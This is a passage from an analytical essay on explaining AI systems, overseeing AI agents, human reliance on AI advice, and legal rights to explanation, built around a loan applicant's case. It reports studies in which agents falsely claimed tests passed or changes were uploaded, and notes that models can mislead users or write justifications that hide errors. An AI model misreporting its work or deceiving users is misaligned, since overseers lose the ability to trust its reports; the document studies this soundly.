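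The summaries' errors are more worrying. In one summary, the agent reported that all tests had passed when it had run none. In another, it reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the log showed no upload. Agents also abandoned an average of 28 per cent of their planned steps. The further they departed from the plan, the more the order of events in the summary resembled the plan rather than the log. If the lending agent planned to confirm each applicant's identity but skipped this for Maria, the officer couldn't rely on its summary to reveal the omission.

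She could read the log instead, but people miss errors there too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm supervise an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Others found the log so long and repetitive that they had trouble returning to it after doing something else.

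The researchers then tried three shorter displays on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. This time they had to judge whether finished answers were right:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements met and assumptions made | 65% | 100% |

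Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people's reasons help explain why the flowchart did badly. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked sensible. The list drew attention to the decisions the agent had made on its own, such as assuming that the family lived outside the state.

A third study, also with 12 people, tested an improved display based on this list. Participants found errors faster, but their judgements were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that a different visual display raised eight people's accuracy from 80 to 93 per cent. Those people answered questions about what the agent had done and produced and where its run had gone wrong, so they were mostly looking up information. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants had to decide whether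 the outcome was right, which is harder because the agent may have left out something they would never think to look up.

It may be better to involve people while the agent is working. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that divides its work into steps the user can inspect and change. Users found errors that a later review would have missed. But a loan officer who had to follow forty applications step by step might save no time by using the agent.

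One option is to interrupt her only for actions she can't undo. Of the 355,942 actions in the coding sessions, 1,148, or 0.3 per cent, matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as deleting whole folders. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for a person to read each request properly. But the pattern covered only a few kinds of command. Sending an email is also irreversible, and an agent that corresponds with applicants would send emails throughout the day.

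### An assistant that explains itself

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should help people understand them, as a good teacher would. In conversation, the model would work out what the user knows and where she is confused, and offer explanations she hadn't thought to request. The user and the model would each form a mental model of the other. For example, if Maria asked her assistant to check a contract and seemed to assume that it knew the latest law, the assistant would tell her that it might not, and suggest a question that would show her the difference between its knowledge and the current law.

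For harder material, the model would identify what the learner can almost do alone. The grandmasters had only AlphaZero's moves to learn from, but Kim and colleagues imagine a version that talks, detects that a player understands sacrifices but not long-term positional play, and chooses puzzles to suit.

A model could also use this skill to mislead people, since if it can predict which explanation Maria will find clear, it can also predict which falsehood she will find convincing. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may not suit a model that deceives people successfully, and that methods that examine a network's internals are better for high-stakes uses. They argue that most advanced models don't yet show severe, overt deception, so people should learn what they can while models cooperate. They also suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal computations,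 as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery, and check whether its answers contradict the changes they made.

This might work for researchers, but Maria can't intervene on the model, and she may not know enough to notice when it contradicts itself. She could also misunderstand the model without being deceived. A model that overestimates its own abilities would lead her to overestimate them too, and a developer that trained it to please users might find that they like longer explanations.

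Kim and colleagues report no trial of their proposal and say one would be hard to design because every conversation goes differently. Researchers could still have people talk to an assistant about its abilities and, after the conversation ends, predict which of twenty new tasks it will fail. If people who had never asked the assistant about itself predicted better, its explanations would have done harm, even if they seemed clear.

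## Does understanding lead to better use?

People who can predict which tasks an AI system will fail at don't necessarily use it well. A loan officer may know that the lender's model ignores high earners' debts and still approve a high earner's loan because the model recommends it. She may also trust a model without understanding it, and understanding it may lead her to distrust it.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

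Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust, as the officer would if her manager told her to follow every score. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and not when it is wrong, which requires people to tell good advice from bad.

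Suppose the officer practises on 100 past borrowers, and the lender knows which of them repaid. The model's advice is right for 80 and wrong for 20. The lender then adds a friendly explanation to each recommendation, the officer comes to trust the model more, and she goes through another 100 cases of the same kind:

| | She follows the advice | She goes against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The advice is right (80 cases) | Appropriate reliance: 70 before, 74 after | Under-reliance: 10 before, 6 after |
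| The advice is wrong (20 cases) | Over-reliance: 5 before, 12 after | Appropriate reliance: 15 before, 8 after |

As her trust rose, she followed the advice 86 times instead of 75. But she made 82 correct decisions instead of 85, because she gained four by following more good advice and lost seven by following more bad advice. A researcher who only gave her a questionnaire about trust would have judged the explanation a success.

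Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that met their criteria and measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Attempts to improve it helped in seven of the studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

### The argument from explanations to decisions

People who recommend explanations as an aid to decisions often reason roughly like this:

1. An explanation gives people an understanding of the system.
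2. People who understand the system can better tell when its advice is right, so they rely on it more appropriately.
3. People who rely on advice more appropriately make better decisions.
4. So explanations lead to better decisions.

Forward and counterfactual simulation test premise 1. Premise 2 is harder to test, because researchers would have to measure each person's understanding and then see how that person responds to good and bad advice. Most experiments instead test the conclusion by giving an explanation to some people and not to others, then comparing their decisions. If decisions don't improve, researchers can't tell whether people failed to understand the system or understood it and still relied on it badly.

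Premise 3 holds only if "better" means better than the same person would have done alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people who sort images into 1,000 classes with help from an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is right, and they answer for themselves when it is wrong. Avery's accuracy rises from 80 per cent alone to 82 per cent with the AI (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and Blake's rises from 50 to 55 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). Both improve, but Blake is still far less accurate than Avery even though they rely on the AI equally well.

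Judging reliance by outcomes also has a problem. Suppose the model recommends two applicants with identical figures, the officer approves both, and one repays while the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, her reliance was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, though she had no way to tell the two apart. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to ask whether she followed whichever she could expect to be more accurate, her own judgment or the model's.

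### Predicting a system and deciding with it

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results about premise 1 carry over to decisions. In one experiment, 183 people looked at photographs of meals and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge each meal's fat content to be above a certain percentage. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The AI's explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

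| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the two explanations, but one made people much better at catching the AI's mistakes. People who made decisions preferred the other.

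Buçinca and colleagues think the prediction task takes more effort, because people must study the explanation to predict the AI but can ignore the explanation when they judge a meal. In a further study, 11 people thought aloud while making decisions, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Talking may have made them pay attention to the explanations. The group was small, but repeating the two main experiments gave the same main results.

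People who saw explanations got 74 per cent of their decisions right, compared with 68 per cent for those who saw only the AI's advice and 46 per cent for those without AI. But the AI itself was right 75 per cent of the time, so people would have done about as well by following it blindly.

### Explanations that persuade

The same difficulty affected many earlier experiments. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) discusses one in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Accuracy was 51 per cent for people alone, 75 per cent for people with an AI that explained itself, and 87 per cent for the AI alone. When the AI is so much more accurate than people, an explanation that merely persuades them to agree with it will raise their accuracy.

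Bansal and colleagues therefore used AIs that were about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a short written argument.

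In all three tasks, people who had the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89 per cent when the AI showed only its confidence and 88 per cent when it also highlighted the words behind its prediction. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer led people to accept more of the AI's advice, which made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations that the researchers wrote or chose did no better.

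Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, the explanation of the recommended answer improved decisions by about 5 per cent. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have noticed the mistakes and become more careful. The study didn't measure how well anyone understood the AI, so it is evidence against the argument's conclusion but doesn't show whether premise 1 or premise 2 is wrong.

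*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern with explanations written by language models. These explanations made people rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance may be a choice, in which people weigh the work of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may just accept the advice.

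In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path through the maze, which crossed a wall whenever the recommendation was wrong.

- In small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In large ones, which were tedious to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance.
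- Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to check than a highlighted path, and people who got them relied more on wrong advice.
- When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed wrong advice.
- People relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

So explanations can improve reliance, at least when they make mistakes easy to see. But these studies don't support premise 2. The highlighted path showed people whether an answer was right, even if they knew nothing about how the AI searched the maze or which mazes were difficult for it. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible error, whereas real explanations seldom reveal mistakes so reliably.

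### The combined evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. It expresses each result as g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Showing people the AI's explanations made no significant difference, and neither did showing its confidence.

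Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people classified birds with 81 per cent accuracy and an AI with 73, and together they reached 90. In another with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, and together they reached 69, which was below the AI's accuracy alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to override advice. If so, appropriate reliance may depend more on understanding the task than on understanding the AI.

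The same researchers published a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), on 26 October 2026, which covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the researchers checked the agents' work on a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed this comparison).

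This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That may mean that language models give more useful explanations than older systems did. But explanations would produce the same gains if they just persuaded people to follow an AI that outperformed them. The researchers call the finding exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

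### False trust in a language model's answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on people who mostly couldn't check the answers. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged whether eight answers were right, and four of them were wrong. There were five groups of 25:

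| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

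False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Since half of all answers were wrong, someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust rate of about 50 per cent.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, and people who saw the full trace accepted no more wrong answers than that group. One-sided arguments increased acceptance of wrong answers, and showing arguments both for and against an answer reduced it. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce differences of this size.

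The results also depended on whether people thought they could solve the problem themselves. Each cell gives accuracy, then false trust:

| What people saw | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it given more time" | "I cannot solve this" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
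| Summary of the trace | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Arguments for | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

People who knew the answer were most accurate with no explanation, but there were probably few of them, because the researchers chose people unlikely to know it. People who thought they might solve the problem did best with arguments for and against. Those who couldn't solve it did slightly better with the full trace, but were still right less than 60 per cent of the time.

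People's sense of understanding was again a poor guide to how well they judged the AI's answers. They rated the one-sided arguments most helpful for seeing how the AI had reached its answer, though a different model had written them afterwards. People accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36 per cent when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56 per cent, compared with 67 per cent).

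### Explanations as a means of checking

Fok and Weld explain these mixed results by claiming that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. A path through a maze does this, because following a path is much quicker than finding one. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a reliable encyclopedia, the reader can check it at a glance. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader still has to read on, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

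The evidence is a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 21, the explanation didn't let people check the AI's answer, and people with AI didn't outperform both people alone and AI alone. In five, the explanation did let people check the answer, and people with AI outperformed both. In the other three, people with AI outperformed both even though the explanation didn't let them check the answer, but they also did so without the explanation.

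The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations already knowing the studies' results. One of the five successes, the quiz study, is also doubtful, because an earlier paper by Bansal and others, including Fok and Weld, listed it among the studies in which the AI did better alone.

Later studies mostly support the claim. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. They worked faster when shown relevant passages than when they searched the whole document, and the quality of their results was similar. They were also fast when a language model explained whether the document supported the answer, but they relied on the explanation too much and became less accurate.

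A written justification may not help people check an answer, even when it contains all the steps. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students to judge a model's answers to mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the justification, a difference that may be due to chance. The researchers then used language models as readers to compare justifications from seven models. The more accurate models tended to write justifications that made their errors harder to detect. Rewording the justifications didn't help, but adding outside information, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the problem, did.

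Many decisions allow only a partial check. The officer can use an explanation of Maria's score to check the arithmetic and the figures on file, but not whether Maria would repay, because that depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. Even if the explanation reveals that the model used a bad reason, its advice could still be correct.

### Why checking answers isn't enough

Fok and Weld are right that people don't need to understand an AI system to use a single answer that they can check. The explanation doesn't have to be faithful to how the system reached its answer. An AI could guess the exit to a maze and draw a path to it afterwards, and people could still check the answer by following the path. But Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do, and that explanations have other uses,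 such as auditing.

People who use a system repeatedly have to decide which answers to check. If the officer handles 400 applications a month and a proper check takes 15 minutes, checking them all would take 100 hours. If she knows that the model ignores debt above an income of 60, she can check the ten high earners with large debts in two and a half hours. Fok and Weld give a similar example of photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to fail there. People also need some knowledge of when the system fails if they are to follow whichever is likely to be more accurate, their own judgment or the system's answer.

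The claim that understanding leads to better use is a weaker version of premise 2, and there is little evidence for it. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see how a model worked were worse at correcting its serious mistakes. General knowledge of a model's weights may be less useful than one specific fact about where the model goes wrong. Researchers could test this by telling some loan officers where their model goes wrong, then comparing how many bad recommendations they and the other officers catch over several months.

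Someone who contests a decision can't rely on checking its outcome either, because nobody will find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Redoing the arithmetic wouldn't help Maria if her file still listed the car loan she had paid off. She has to know that correcting the file would change the result.

Checking individual decisions can also miss systematic errors, no matter how many decisions are checked. An auditor could go through a thousand decisions, find that each one follows the formula, and still miss that the formula treats high earners more leniently. She could detect this with statistics, but only if she knew enough about the model to compare the right groups. It also matters whether explanations are faithful. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were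 misleading as when they truthfully revealed the bias.

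## How much understanding people are owed

Maria can't contest the lender's refusal unless she understands it, but the lender has little reason to explain it, since explanations take staff time and can lead to complaints. She may get an explanation only if she has a right to one. Philosophers disagree about whether she has a moral right to one, and the law gives her more of a right in Europe than in most of the United States.

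### The argument from self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest in informed self-advocacy. By this she means being able to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A limit on what decision-makers may do amounts to a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a lasting threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has a cost that everyone affected could reasonably accept.
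2. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions that have power over them and that they can't avoid.
3. Opaque rules threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
5. The cost of providing explanations is tolerable.
6. So people have a right to explanations.

The interest in premise 2 includes being able to plan, as Maria would if she paid off debt before applying, and to get mistakes corrected. It also includes being able to say what she thinks of the rules, which she can't do without knowing them. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, never learns what he is accused of, so he can't disprove the charge and couldn't have avoided it. Maria could try another lender, but Vredenburgh also counts institutions as unavoidable if people would lose too much by staying out of them, and people without access to credit can lose a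 great deal.

Premise 3 applies to human institutions as well as computers. People run the court in Kafka's *The Trial*, and a welfare office with unwritten rules can be as opaque as a neural network.

To support premise 4, Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. This was evidence of possible discrimination but not an explanation. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, recognized the possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't know what a "red" score was supposed to measure, or whether it was a good measure. They would need to know the employer's reasons for using the test.

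Vredenburgh has fairly general explanations in mind. To correct a mistake or comment on a rule, people need the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need the rule and some facts about what usually helps people satisfy it. For example, Australia's government looked for welfare fraud with an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 26,000 in six months, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing, the algorithm would count her as earning 1,000 a fortnight while she claimed. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could spot and correct such mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

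### Costs, fairness tests and aspirin

Premise 5 faces a dilemma because a true explanation of a complex system may be too complicated for most people to use, while a simple one may be false. Tailoring explanations to each person would cost too much. Vredenburgh replies that decision-makers can describe their rules at a high level, and that people should have free expert help in using these descriptions. For systems that nobody can interpret, she relies partly on simpler models that imitate them, but these models can be wrong about some cases.

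She accepts that this won't always be good enough. When the stakes are high and a decision does harm or withholds something people are entitled to, she thinks the right forbids systems whose rules people have no chance to understand. She treats credit as an entitlement when she discusses American law. So on her view the lender might have to give up an unreadable network even if it was slightly more accurate than the formula.

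Krishnan's advice to pursue goals such as fair lending directly is also an objection to premise 4. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that treating interpretability as the problem to solve makes people overlook other solutions. Her examples of the real aims are justification and non-discrimination, but the argument could extend to safety and accountability. An engineer can test a system for dangerous outputs, and a law can make lenders liable for their mistakes, without anyone interpreting the model. These measures may protect people better than letters that few will read.

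But to make the lender pay for a mistake, somebody has to show that it made one, and statistics about fairness or safety won't reveal an error in one person's file. So Krishnan gives a good reason to add tests, but not to give up explanations.

The philosopher Alex John London raised a different objection in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Trials and experience showed that the drugs worked. London argues that for medical AI, too, careful tests of accuracy matter more than explanations of how it works.

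This is a strong argument against the view that Maria is owed an account of a network's inner workings. But a patient on lithium knows what it is for, can usually refuse it and can report whether it helps. Maria can't get the loan without a score, and nobody will find out whether she would have repaid. The lender could test its refusals only by lending to some of the people it would normally refuse, which would probably cost it money. And even a drug that has passed every trial can harm a patient who is prescribed it because of someone else's test results.

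In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their argument seems right about a duty to explain every automated decision in detail, but it is less convincing against a right that applies only to serious decisions and covers only what people need in order to plan or complain. Vredenburgh defends a right close to this one, and the EU's highest court has found a similar right in European law.

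### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer, without human involvement, makes a decision that significantly affects them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation.

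In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a bad credit risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

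The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so the agency can't just send her a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

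The Court's reasoning resembles Vredenburgh's. The GDPR gives people a right to contest such decisions, and the Court held that this right wouldn't fully protect people who couldn't understand the reasons for a decision before contesting it.

An expert in Vienna had wanted the woman to get much more, including the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers. She could have used the list to check whether the agency was telling the truth. The Court didn't adopt these requirements. Maria can therefore demand a true account, but not necessarily everything she needs to check it.

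The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires these interests to be weighed in each case.

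Lenders can't easily avoid these duties by buying scores from an agency and making the final decision themselves. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 judgment, calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. We assume that the formula Maria's lender uses counts as an AI system, since training produced its weights, though lawyers might dispute this because the formula is so simple.

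Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its abilities and limits, notice when something is wrong, and override it, but neither article requires anyone to write to Maria.

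Article 86, as worded in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, does entitle people like her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It applies to decisions based on the system's output, so it also covers cases where a loan officer looks at the score and then decides.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then won't have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly.

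It is unclear whether Maria can rely on Article 86 yet. According to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, it has applied since 2 August 2026, because it isn't in any of the postponed parts of the Act. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. Maria could reply that the Act already lists credit scoring. Until a court decides, she would do better to rely on the GDPR.

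The amendment also weakened a duty to the loan officer. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before most of them used machine learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant can get a statement of the principal reasons. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. But according to the official commentary, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Missed payments" and "amount of debt" would be enough, though they don't show what would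 have changed the result.

The rule is still in force, but in May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew 67 guidance documents. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. The list in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* includes a 2022 circular that warned lenders they couldn't use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons. Lenders and applicants can no longer point to the circular as the CFPB's interpretation of the rule.

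The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns statements of reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than another, even unintentionally. That makes Krishnan's approach harder to apply to American lending. A statistician can still show that a model disadvantages a group, but under Regulation B the lender no longer has to justify the model for that reason.

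Colorado is adding its own duties. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027 banks there must disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show rejected applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct errors. PYMNTS (2026) reports in *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* that the state's rules go beyond the decision to lend.

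### The duties as abilities

Each of these duties asks for some of the abilities that make up understanding:

| Duty | Position in December 2026 | Ability it calls for | What would satisfy it in Maria's case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | In force | Maria recognises which data counted and assesses the decision well enough to contest it | On request, a short account of her data, the method and what would have changed the result |
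| AI Act, Article 13 | Starts on 2 December 2027 | The lender's staff recognise what a score means and can explain it | No notice to her, but instructions that tell staff about the exception at 60 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Starts on 2 December 2027 | The loan officer assesses scores, roughly predicts them and intervenes | No notice to her, but an officer who can override the score |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not postponed, but open to dispute | Maria recognises the system's role and assesses the main grounds | A statement that the score decided her case, and what lowered it |
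| US Regulation B | In force | Maria recognises the main reasons | "Missed payments; amount of debt" |
| Colorado's law | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Maria assesses whether the data are right and intervenes if not | A list of her figures and a way to correct them |

None of these duties would let Maria predict how the lender treats other people. The GDPR may let her predict the effect of changes to her own figures, if a court requires that kind of information.

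### A notice for Maria

If Maria asked the lender for an explanation under the GDPR, it could send her this:

> We refused your loan application. A computer program made the decision. The program used three facts about you: your income of 40,000, your debts of 20,000 (a car loan of 14,000 and a credit card balance of 6,000) and your two missed payments. It gives one point for each thousand you earn. It takes off half a point for each thousand you owe and six points for each missed payment. You scored 18, and we lend to people who score 25 or more. With the same income and missed payments, we would have lent to you if your debts had been 6,000 or less. With the same debts and missed payments, you would have needed an income of at least 47,000. One missed payment instead of two would not have been enough. If any of these facts is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can write to us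 or call. A member of staff who can change the decision will look at your case.

This would probably meet the Court's standard because it identifies the data, describes the method the lender used, and shows how different figures would have changed the result. The Court objected to sending people a complex formula and nothing else, but the formula here is simple arithmetic in words. Listing the debts separately matters because Maria might not realise that a total of 20,000 still included her car loan.

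If the lender used a neural network, it couldn't describe the scoring so simply. It could still run the network on altered applications to find out which changes would have got Maria the loan, and a court might accept that as an explanation. But it couldn't just give a plausible story about how the network works, because the Court requires an account of what the lender actually did.

The notice leaves out the exception for high earners. The Court's wording concerns how the lender used Maria's own data, so she probably can't demand to know about a rule that made no difference to her. The notice falls short of Vredenburgh's standard because it gives no reasons for the rules, and Maria can't object to an exception she has never heard of. In a fuller notice, the lender might explain that it counts missed payments because borrowers who had missed some before were more likely to default. It would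 also have to explain why debt stops counting for incomes above 60,000. The lender may not want to disclose the reason if it is that a manager wanted wealthy customers.

A judge who finds the notice clear may be wrong about how applicants will read it. The lender could test it by inventing files for 100 people, putting an error in half the files, and sending each person a file with the notice. It would ask everyone to find any mistakes and say what they would do next. If most people whose files had errors missed them, the notice wouldn't be serving its purpose, even if each sentence was easy to read.

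### What the lender may want to hide

Some applicants could use the notice to game the score. Suppose Maria did still owe the 14,000 on her car. She could borrow the money privately from her brother, pay off the car loan and apply again with a recorded debt of 6,000. She would score 25 and get the loan, though she would owe as much as before. The exception is even easier to exploit. An applicant with an income of 58, a debt of 80 and no missed payments scores 58 − 40 = 18. If he works enough overtime to reach an income of 61, the lender ignores his debt and he scores 61.

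Vredenburgh discusses gaming only in a footnote. She points out that it happens when a rule relies on a proxy, a measure that stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. If a ranking of universities counts recreational facilities, universities may build gyms without making students better off. She recommends telling people what causes the desired outcome, so that they work on that instead. This could help applicants who want to become better borrowers, but it won't stop someone who knows the cut-off and only wants to get past it.

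The lender could deal with the private loan by asking about such debts and checking bank statements. It could stop people exploiting the exception by replacing the sudden jump at 60 with a gradual change. If it kept the exception secret instead, the badly designed rule would remain, and applicants who heard about it from friends could still use it. The risk of gaming is a better reason to hide the details of fraud checks, and the AI Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit.

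Explanations can also expose practices that a lender would rather not defend. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. An applicant who learned that her rent history had counted against her could ask why, and an auditor would know which records to examine.

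### Understanding by proxy

Some people can't use even a good notice, because they struggle with numbers, don't read the language well or have no time. Vredenburgh thinks they should have free experts and advocates, much like welfare caseworkers. When Indiana tried automating welfare decisions, people received refusals that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. Before that, they could phone a caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing.

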